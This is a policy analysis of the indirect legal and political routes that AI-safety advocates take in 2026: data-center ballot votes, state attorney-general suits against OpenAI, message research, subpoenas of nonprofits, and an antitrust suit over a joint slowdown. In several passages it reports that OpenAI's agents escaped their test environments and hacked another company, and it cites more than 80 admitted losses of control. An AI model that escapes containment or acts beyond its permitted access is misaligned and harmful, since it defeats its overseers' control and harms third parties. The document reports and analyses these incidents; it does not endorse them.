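Forty of the 41 jurisdictions that voted on data centers on November 3, 2026, voted against letting companies build them unchecked, according to *Will Democrats splinter on AI?* (Irwin, Hashim and Ford, 2026). The news site Capital B reported that month that opponents talked mainly about electricity bills, water use and air pollution. People worried about the local water supply could cast the same vote as people worried about superintelligence without knowing of each other.

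Safety advocates disagree about how much credit they deserve for these results. Before the election, safety groups insisted that AI would move votes, and industry-funded groups accused them of preparing to take credit for other people's wins. *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that fewer than 0.5 percent of voters in an open-ended New York Times/Siena poll named AI or data centers as the most important issue. Yet nearly every local measure passed or went the opponents' way. People can feel strongly about a building site near their home without letting it decide their vote for senator.

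The votes could affect AI development anyway. Goldman Sachs warned investors to expect temporary bans that might cover about 45 percent of planned growth in American data center capacity. That would slow some training, but a town can't vote on what a company trains in the data centers it already has, and companies can build elsewhere. They can also offer to pay for their own power supply and give a town money for schools, which may satisfy voters who were worried about their bills. Irwin and colleagues report that business-friendly Democrats already prefer such community benefit agreements to bans.

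### The alliances behind the lawsuits

Forty-four attorneys general signed the August 2025 letter to AI companies about children and chatbots. The National Association of Attorneys General named two Republicans and two Democrats, from Tennessee, South Carolina, Illinois and North Carolina, as the letter's leaders. A year later, the Iowa Attorney General's Office organized the letter telling OpenAI to halt its hacking tests, and all 15 attorneys general who signed it were Republicans. Seven of the eight who sued in October were also Republicans. Newsroom America remarked on the "notable partisan cast" and contrasted the eight with the 42 attorneys general who took on Meta in 2023.

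The coalition seems to shrink as its requests become more demanding, as the European research on AI regulation would predict. But some decline was inevitable, because signing a letter takes little effort and suing takes years of staff time and money. Forty-two attorneys general, led by New York, are still investigating OpenAI, and several may sue once they have documents. Democrats have also sued, and Bonta filed the suit that addresses testing in the most detail. There are now two groups of officials with similar legal theories and no common demand.

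The Republicans' participation is still very valuable to safety advocates. These officials belong to Trump's party, but they are suing a company that signed his voluntary accord and asking courts to restrict self-improving models while his administration tries to limit state AI laws. Most of their public statements are about children, though, so they might settle for a child-safety deal. Six of the eight states also elected an attorney general in November, three weeks after the suits, and a new one can drop or reshape a predecessor's case. The law firm WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) advises companies to review their exposure in states with new attorneys general.

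The four nonprofits suing five developers under California's Unfair Competition Law form a smaller but more varied coalition. They are a consumer group (Public Citizen), a child-safety group (the Heat Initiative), an education fund and the Alliance for Secure AI, which had run separate advertisements aimed at the left and the right. All four demand a halt to more advanced models, which is what many safety advocates want most, and the consumer and child-safety groups made that demand in their own names. In most of the other campaigns, safety groups instead supported someone else's cause.

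The alliance's variety may help less in court than in a legislature, although its older groups help establish standing. No official with the power to grant the request has endorsed it. The five companies could also offer better protections for children, which would force the Heat Initiative to decide whether it was suing over children or superintelligence.

### The campaigns against the five conditions

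The table compares the campaigns with the conditions that studies of lobbying suggest. The two lawsuits are unresolved, so only the other six cases provide evidence about results.

| Campaign | Different kinds of members | Heavily contested | An official with power wanted it | One specific demand | Could a member settle alone? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Against the federal ban, July 2025 | Yes, very | Yes | Yes: Cantwell, and Blackburn in the end | Yes: remove it | Yes, and Blackburn did for a day | Won, 99 to 1 |
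| SB 1047, 2024 | Yes | Yes | Legislators did; the governor didn't | Yes | Not tested | Vetoed |
| SB 53, 2025 | Yes | Yes, but less | Yes | Yes, but smaller | Not tested | Signed |
| AB 1064, 2025 | Mostly children's groups | Yes | Legislators did; the governor didn't | Yes | Yes: Common Sense did later | Vetoed |
| SB 1119, 2026 | Mostly children's groups | Less, since OpenAI backed it | Yes | Yes, after the split | Common Sense had already tried | Signed |
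| Data center votes, 2026 | Probably | Yes | Voters decided | Locally, yes | Yes, town by town | Won in 40 of 41 places |
| Eight states v. OpenAI | No: all attorneys general | Yes | They brought the suits; judges will decide | Yes | Yes, over children | Pending |
| Four nonprofits v. five developers | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Possibly | Pending |

The variety of a coalition's members doesn't explain which coalitions won. SB 1047 lost with a broader coalition than SB 1119 had. The support of whoever made the final decision fits the results much better, but that explanation is nearly circular unless it also covers why Newsom changed his mind. In both pairs of California bills, he vetoed the first and signed a successor within a year. A leading developer publicly backed each successor, Anthropic for SB 53 and OpenAI for SB 1119. Newsom had less to fear from signing once the industry had split.

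This suggests that one company's support may be worth more to a coalition than that of several additional nonprofits. Yandle's bootleggers are a warning that a company joining late will want to help write the details. Anthropic backed a bill without the shutdown requirement, and OpenAI backed one that treated chatbots more leniently than social media. But a coalition can accept a company's support without accepting its draft, as SB 1119 shows by including audits and a right to sue that the joint ballot measure had lacked or limited.

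The cases also suggest that separate deals are common but don't always succeed. Blackburn's failed because lawyers could show her overnight that it wouldn't deliver what she had been promised. The Common Sense deal failed because its critics had time to organize. The two nonprofit campaigns over OpenAI's restructuring wanted different outcomes, but they never faced a deal that satisfied only one of them. A well-drafted private offer to one member, with a short deadline, would be a harder test than any AI coalition has yet passed.

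### What the 2027 Congress will test

Democrats take control of both houses on January 3, 2027, and WilmerHale expects AI to top the agenda. It predicts more legislation, along with hearings and subpoenas on how developers test models before release and monitor them afterward. It advises companies to make sure their voluntary commitments match what they tell Congress and state attorneys general. Morrison Foerster's *What a Democratic Congress Means for Oversight in 2027* (2026) expects Congress and attorneys general to investigate the same issues in parallel. For the alliances behind the lawsuits, a congressional committee would be a new partner that can compel documents without first showing a judge that it has a case. But the firm also notes that subpoenas are hard to enforce and that committees usually end up negotiating.

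Loss of control will have to compete with other issues for lawmakers' attention. Hendrix and Jackson (2026), in *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*, track what lawmakers say they will investigate. "AI companies and policy" is one of ten categories, with others including data centers, surveillance and the White House's ties to industry. The latest entry, in late November, concerned Nvidia and the Commerce Department. But Irwin and colleagues think public investigations of how companies responded to the recent hacking incidents are imminent.

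Passing a law will require Democrats to agree on what they want. They won with very different candidates, and Irwin and colleagues describe several camps. Progressives around Senator Bernie Sanders favor bans on building and protections for workers, while business-friendly members prefer milder versions of both. A third group wants to start with measures most people already accept, such as the disclosure rules of California and New York, and a fourth has adopted the safety lobby's demands for outside audits and limits on chip exports. One party insider told them, "There is no plan. It's just various tribes warring in the dark." Opposing the 2025 ban was easier because Democrats only had to agree to vote against it.

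Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, is more optimistic. He expects a bill with tough safety standards, mandatory testing and narrower preemption than the FRONTIER Act's to pass within a few months. Campaign groups that favor safety rules did well in the midterms, and the industry's main group lost the only competitive race it entered, so members of Congress have less reason to fear it. But Democrats have about 55 seats in the Senate, where most bills need 60 votes. Trump would also have to sign the bill, and he has wanted to override state laws for more than a year.

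If he insists on preemption, negotiators will probably return to something like section 9(b). Attorneys general would keep their consumer statutes, musicians the ELVIS Act and parents the chatbot laws, and only the frontier safety laws would be preempted. Floor preemption might not avoid the problem, because somebody would have to decide whether a state's law is "more protective" than the federal one, which Broadband Breakfast lists among the open questions. Transformer guessed in 2025 that the rest of the coalition would not have fought for laws like SB 1047. A vote on a provision like 9(b) would show whether these allies will oppose a bill that leaves their own laws in place.

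## What do safety advocates gain and lose by the indirect route?

Since 2024, groups that worry mainly about losing control of AI have put much of their effort into disputes over charity, children and consumer protection. That work has brought them evidence and powerful allies, but it has also exposed them to subpoenas and may have led the public to worry about risks other than loss of control.

### Documents that outlive the lawsuit

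OpenAI doesn't have to answer letters from Encode AI or the Midas Project. Bonta's investigators could demand answers, and they got an admission of more than 80 losses of control. But investigators usually keep what they collect confidential until they use it. If Bonta had settled before filing his complaint, safety advocates might never have learned that number.

Evidence from a public trial is available to everyone. Florida sued OpenAI two weeks after Musk lost his case against the company, and the Florida Attorney General based part of the complaint on information that Musk's case had made public.

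| Evidence from Musk's case | What Florida quotes | Where Florida got it |
|---|---|---|
| The diary of Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president | A 2017 entry asking what would "take me to $1B", and another saying the founders couldn't claim to be committed to the nonprofit | News reports of the trial |
| The deposition of Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist | His view, which he had sent to the board, that Altman showed "a consistent pattern of lying" | A transcript on the online forum LessWrong |
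| The testimony of Tasha McCauley, a former director | Her description of a "toxic culture of lying" | A legal news site |
| Altman's own testimony | His claim to be "an honest and trustworthy business person" | Reuters |

Only the diary and Sutskever's memos to the board are internal documents. Florida quoted both at second hand, and at trial its lawyers would need the originals or the witnesses. But they now know the diary exists and can ask for it by name. Musk's lawyers used it to argue that the founders had betrayed a charity. Florida uses it to argue that OpenAI wanted profit while it told customers that safety came first. Musk's defeat did not affect that argument, because he lost for suing too late, which had nothing to do with whether the evidence was true.

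Florida's complaint takes chat logs from private suits, including one by the parents of Adam Raine, and much of its account of OpenAI's safety practices from a New Yorker article of April 2026. Most of what the complaint shares with Musk's case concerns money and Altman's honesty, and very little of it helps anyone judge whether OpenAI can control its models. Safety advocates would probably most value the article's report that a team working on the control of very capable AI got 1 or 2 percent of OpenAI's computing power, after OpenAI had promised it 20 percent.

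The team's researchers had complained about this for years, mostly to others in the field. James Uthmeier, a Republican attorney general, has now raised it in a court in Highlands County, in rural Florida. He also quotes a 2015 blog post in which Altman wrote that a superhuman machine might wipe people out while pursuing some other goal. In a design-defect count, Uthmeier alleges that the defendants knew ChatGPT could cause "according to them—the extinction of humanity" and released it anyway. No safety group could have gotten that allegation into court by asking him to regulate extinction risk. The next paragraph of his complaint begins "More immediately" and returns to suicide and violence.

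### Do other causes drown out loss of control?

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the charge that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read five news headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity, about present harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits. A control group read nothing. Everyone then rated how capable AI was of causing each kind of outcome. In later versions, they also rated how likely the outcomes were within ten years and how serious they would be.

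Reading the extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. It did not consistently lower their concern about present harms. In the second experiment, people who had read the headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which fell just short of statistical significance after correction for multiple tests. There was no such drop in the third and largest experiment. In every group, people thought present harms were more likely than catastrophe.

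Those results apply to people who had just read a few headlines. A 2026 review, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, points out that they don't show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. Voters can worry about two things at once, but an attorney general's consumer division has a fixed number of lawyers. Hoes and Gilardi also focus on whether extinction stories crowd out concern about present harms. An advocate who supports a child-safety suit needs to know about the reverse effect, whether stories about children crowd out concern about extinction.

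The case for leading with other issues rests on a message-testing survey. In October 2025, *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) asked 1,063 Americans which messages would make them most likely to sign a petition or contact a representative. It tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes. Each person answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four randomly chosen messages, so a typical respondent saw every message about three times. Jobs and children ranked highest. Existential risk ranked last overall and was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, mainly with Trump voters and the oldest respondents.

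This method ranks messages against each other but can't show whether any of them would change someone's mind or get them to act. Two of the four researchers work for the Seismic Foundation, which promotes this approach to campaigning. In the focus groups, people who worried about their own jobs rarely saw politics as the answer, which complicates the result for jobs. Trippenbach and his co-authors expect that people mobilized over jobs and children will create demand for rules that also reduce catastrophic risk. Their strategy depends on this, but the study doesn't test it, which is its most important limitation for the indirect route. Someone who wants chatbots to check users' ages may have no opinion about how a company tests an unreleased model.

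Polls suggest that voters agree with safety advocates about loss of control when a pollster raises it. In the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a June survey of 1,007 likely voters, 84 percent said Congress should ensure that the risk of losing control is addressed. A guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems drew support from 88 percent of Democrats and 83 percent of Republicans. The institute campaigns for regulation, and people tend to agree with statements of this kind. Elsewhere in the poll, majorities of 59 to 78 percent supported oversight, depending on the wording.

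But voters can agree in this way without giving anything up. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a post on a forum for the effective altruism movement, contrasts the largest AI safety protest with data center town meetings so crowded that they had to move outdoors. It also cites a Seismic survey in which public concern about loss of control fell from 67 to 36 percent in two years. Trippenbach and colleagues, who also draw on Seismic's research, say this concern has held steady at about 60 percent. The trend is too uncertain to support either strategy.

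### What the Hugging Face attack changed

The most useful evidence on messages comes from just before and after the details of the attack became widely known. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups of conservative and liberal men and women, who turned a dial to show how they felt about each part of a message as they listened. In the first round, in late July, they heard that people should fear a catastrophe because Musk, Altman and Amodei did. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the second round, in August, the researchers replaced the executives' fears with a simple account of how OpenAI's agents escaped and hacked another company, and both liberals and conservatives found the future risks plausible.

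The summary gives no sample sizes or scores, and the researchers also changed other parts of the script, so the attack may not explain the whole difference. The direction of the difference still matters, because Trippenbach and colleagues had warned that films like *Terminator* make AI takeover sound like fantasy. The second script admitted that the danger sounded like Hollywood, and participants responded by naming films and taking the danger more seriously. Bonta, by contrast, dismissed "science fiction fantasies" in his own case.

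Engagious also found in its first round that, whether or not people feared a catastrophe, they supported six proposed policies, including government testing of AI systems, mandatory incident reports and a kill switch. This favors the indirect route, because a campaign for those measures may not need to convince anyone about extinction. The conservatives, who distrusted bureaucracy, preferred specific measures like these to "more regulation" in general.

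Speaking plainly can persuade people who are willing to listen. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the median risk estimate at a Harvard talk rose from 50 to 70 percent, though an audience that starts at 50 percent isn't typical and there was no comparison group. The research gives advocates little reason to fear that talking about loss of control will hurt their allies' causes. Before the summer of 2026 it also gave them good reason to think that few people would act on the subject, but that reason is now weaker.

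### Al Capone's taxes

In 1931 much of the country knew that the Chicago gangster Al Capone ran illegal breweries, bribed officials and had his rivals murdered. Prosecutors couldn't easily prove any of it in court, so they convicted him of failing to pay income tax. Lawyers call this a *pretextual* prosecution: the government suspects someone of a serious crime but charges a lesser, unrelated one. The usual objection is that this is unfair to the defendant, but courts nearly always reject that argument because the lesser offense is still a crime.

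The law professors Richman and Stuntz (2005), in *Al Capone's Revenge*, think the public loses more than the defendant does when prosecutors convict a murderer of tax evasion instead of murder. After a murder conviction, voters and the legislators who oversee the police know what happened and whether the police solved it, and would-be murderers know the penalty. A tax conviction makes all of this less clear. According to Richman and Stuntz, gangsters learned from Capone's case to stay out of the newspapers and at least pretend to pay their taxes.

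Prosecutors also lose credibility. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the Justice Department charged terrorism suspects with immigration violations and whatever else it could prove. It then wanted credit for putting terrorists away, though it had never shown in court that these people were terrorists. Richman and Stuntz wanted the law to discourage this practice where there was a realistic alternative, but they did not ask the department to stop, because in these cases there may have been none.

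That exception covers much of the indirect route. Murder was a crime in 1931, but no American statute makes it a crime to train a model that the developer can't control, so Bonta didn't pass over a better charge when he relied on unfair competition law. If Congress passes something like the SAFE AI Act, prosecutors will have a direct charge, and Richman and Stuntz's objection to indirect charges will become much stronger.

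Whether a charge is a pretext also depends on who brings it. Uthmeier appears to care about ChatGPT's effect on teenagers for its own sake, so his charges match his grievance. They don't match the motive of safety advocates who support his suit because they want developers to slow down. Those advocates may end up in the Justice Department's position. If a safety group tells its donors that a settlement on parental controls has made catastrophe less likely, nobody can check the claim.

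Richman and Stuntz concede that an unclear signal did little harm in Capone's case, because voters already knew he was a gangster. Safety advocates can't count on voters already knowing what AI companies have done. Most people in the August focus groups had never heard of the Hugging Face attack, one of the most heavily reported events in AI that year. Many voters may learn what AI companies have done wrong mainly from the charges prosecutors choose to bring.

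The effect on other developers is easier to predict, because their lawyers will look for the cheapest way to avoid the next suit.

| What the state charges | Cheapest way for another developer to avoid the same charge |
|---|---|
| Misuse of a charity's assets | Never become a charity |
| False claims about safe testing | Make fewer claims |
| Harm to children who use a chatbot | Check ages and add parental controls |
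| Running hacking agents in a leaky test environment, as an unfair practice or a nuisance | Contain the agents |

Only the last charge gives developers a reason to do what safety advocates want. A state can bring it with the others, as Bonta did, but then it has to win on that charge too.

### Remedies and settlements

Judges fit an injunction to the violation they have found, so a complaint about one harm tends to produce a remedy for that harm. Florida's June complaint discusses extinction, but it asks the court to make OpenAI warn people about ChatGPT's risks, stop misrepresenting those risks, get parents' consent before collecting data from children under 13, end the practices that broke the law, and pay damages and penalties. OpenAI could probably satisfy most of these demands with a warning screen, a consent form and a large payment.

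The defective design count comes closer to what safety advocates want. In it, Florida suggests that OpenAI could have made a safer product by listening to its own scientists and keeping its safety teams. But Florida seeks only damages on that count. It later moved to bar new models without outside oversight, which shows that a plaintiff can ask for more as a case develops. Florida will still have to connect an order about future models to claims about a chatbot that gave dangerous advice.

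Settlements can also end an inquiry before it produces an answer. Megan Garcia, whose 14-year-old son died by suicide after long conversations with a Character.AI chatbot, won an early ruling in 2025, when a federal judge in Florida declined to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech at that stage. In January 2026, she and several other families agreed to settle with Character.AI and Google. As a result, no appeals court will review the ruling in her case, and the companies' internal records won't come out at a public trial.

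A settlement can require a company to make its internal documents public, as the states' 1998 settlement with the cigarette makers did. Researchers have used those files ever since. Safety advocates could ask attorneys general for the same term, which would probably help them more than an extra few million dollars in penalties. But an attorney general who wants a quick agreement has a reason to drop that demand, because an AI company would resist publishing its test records at least as hard as it would resist paying.

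### Musk's aims and OpenAI's subpoenas

Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI gave safety groups an awkward ally. Encode filed a brief supporting part of his case, arguing that OpenAI had promised to remain a nonprofit and that the public needed it to keep that promise. Musk had other reasons to sue, since he owned a competitor and had bid for the assets his lawsuit was supposed to protect. OpenAI then began investigating whether its critics were working for him.

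At least seven nonprofits that had criticized OpenAI received subpoenas, according to NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025). One was the San Francisco Foundation, a member of the EyesOnOpenAI coalition. On August 19, 2025, a man came to Tyler Johnston's door with legal documents, according to *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* (Field, 2025). Johnston was the only employee of the Midas Project, which had published a 50-page report on OpenAI's history. A sheriff's deputy served Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, at home during dinner with his wife.

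The subpoena to Encode asked for documents about any role Musk played in founding it, and for its communications with him and with Mark Zuckerberg, whom Musk had reportedly tried to bring into his bid. Calvin said there were none. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #15* quotes Calvin as saying that OpenAI also wanted his private communications about SB 53, which was then before the legislature and had nothing to do with Musk's claims. Calvin believes OpenAI used the Musk case as a pretext to intimidate its critics. His complaint is the Capone objection, applied to a company instead of a prosecutor.

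OpenAI says its subpoenas were ordinary litigation. Ars Technica's *OpenAI thinks Elon Musk funded its biggest critics* reported that Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, said Encode had inserted itself into the case by filing a brief, and that asking about its funding was "a routine step in litigation". Kwon also called service by a sheriff standard practice, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*. He denied that OpenAI had opposed SB 53, saying it had only commented on how to harmonize the bill with other standards. The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions* reported that Ann O'Leary, a lawyer for OpenAI, said the company wanted to know whether the groups' backers held stakes in its competitors.

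It was reasonable for OpenAI to ask who funded Encode, because Musk, a billionaire rival, was suing OpenAI on similar grounds and Encode had chosen to take part in the case. That reason applies less well to the other groups, many of which had filed nothing. Some of OpenAI's suspicions were also flimsy. It suspected a link between Musk and one coalition partly because the coalition's chair lived in a house owned by a company called Tesla Place, LLC, whose owners turned out to be an elderly couple. A magistrate judge criticized OpenAI's conduct in discovery, and Joshua Achiam, who led work on OpenAI's mission, wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great".

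A subpoena costs OpenAI very little, but a tiny nonprofit has to find a lawyer and search its files. Insurers afterward refused to cover the Midas Project. The subpoenas did not silence the groups that spoke about them. Newsom signed SB 53 about six weeks after the visit to Calvin's home, and Encode and the Midas Project have kept campaigning. Groups that saw what happened and stayed out of the next campaign are much harder to count.

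The four nonprofits that sued in San Francisco in November have accepted more of this risk than Encode did. As plaintiffs, they must answer the companies' questions under oath if the case gets that far, including how they spent their money, because their standing depends on that spending. The Supreme Court has protected advocacy groups' membership lists since 1958, when it stopped Alabama from obtaining the NAACP's, so a judge may let the nonprofits withhold some names, though they will have to pay lawyers to argue for it.

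### Subscribers sue over a slowdown

On September 12, 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay urging AI companies to slow development together and put more work into safety. Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expressed support the same day. Six days later, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued the four companies in federal court in San Francisco on behalf of paying subscribers nationwide. They argue that if the leading rivals agree to progress more slowly than they would under competition, subscribers get a worse product for their money, just as they would if the companies had agreed on prices (*Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws*, Associated Press report in Fortune, 2026).

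The Sherman Act, the main federal antitrust law, has forbidden agreements that unreasonably restrain trade since 1890. Safety is a weaker defense than most people would expect. An engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to shoddy and dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court struck down the ban in 1978, reasoning that Congress had already chosen competition and that an association couldn't defend a restraint by arguing that competition itself was unsafe.

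The subscribers' main difficulty is proving that there was an agreement. Four executives who publicly praise an idea haven't necessarily promised each other anything, and since 2007 the Supreme Court has required plaintiffs to allege facts that suggest an agreement before they can get documents. The subscribers must also show that a slowdown harmed them. Any company can lawfully slow down on its own. Fortune reported that OpenAI paused training a second time that same month after its agents escaped again.

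None of the four companies had commented by September 19, the day after the suit. Before the suit, Amodei had anticipated the problem and asked the government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman had replied that the companies didn't need to wait for an antitrust exemption, and the subscribers' lawyers will presumably quote him. The case remains a proposed class action until a judge approves the class. Requests to dismiss a case of this size usually take months to decide, so a ruling on whether it can continue is unlikely before 2027.

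Nick Rowley, the subscribers' lead lawyer, sounded like a safety advocate when he said AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between powerful companies were allowed to govern its safety. His clients say they don't object to the companies asking Congress for regulation or an exemption. That position also protects the suit, because antitrust law doesn't normally punish companies for lobbying the government together.

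Even if the subscribers lose, companies now have to weigh the cost of defending such a suit before they discuss a joint slowdown. The pacing framework that Wiener, Bores and Didech proposed as a stopgap would have companies negotiate with each other, so it would face the same claim unless the government approved it. A court order in a state's case avoids this problem, because a company that obeys a judge hasn't agreed on anything with its competitors. But separate state orders are a poor substitute for a single pace that binds every developer, which only a statute or a federal waiver can safely provide.

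### Now that states name the danger

Florida's June 2026 complaint cited the risk of extinction mainly to show that OpenAI knew its product was dangerous. After the Hugging Face attack, the eight states and then Bonta made loss of control part of their claims.

Advocates lose much less by the indirect route in the later cases. They no longer have to choose between an issue officials will act on and the one they care about, and the charge is much closer to their real grievance. The evidence is likely to improve too. Discovery in a case about children produces chat logs and research on teenagers, while discovery in Bonta's case should produce records of what OpenAI's agents did in testing and who knew about it.

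Making safety arguments openly in court also creates a risk that advocates didn't face before. When a judge dismisses a claim about misleading parents, nobody concludes that loss of control is beyond the law's reach. But if a California appeals court ruled that public nuisance doesn't cover tests of unreleased models, developers would cite the decision for years. Legislators might pass a statute to fill the gap, but Congress took nine years to do that for cigarettes.

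The states' incentives haven't changed either, and protections for teenagers are still the easiest terms to agree on. Safety advocates can't veto a settlement that gives up the testing claims. But before any offer arrives, they can ask the attorneys general to settle claims about children separately from claims about testing, so that an agreement on parental controls doesn't end the rest of the case.
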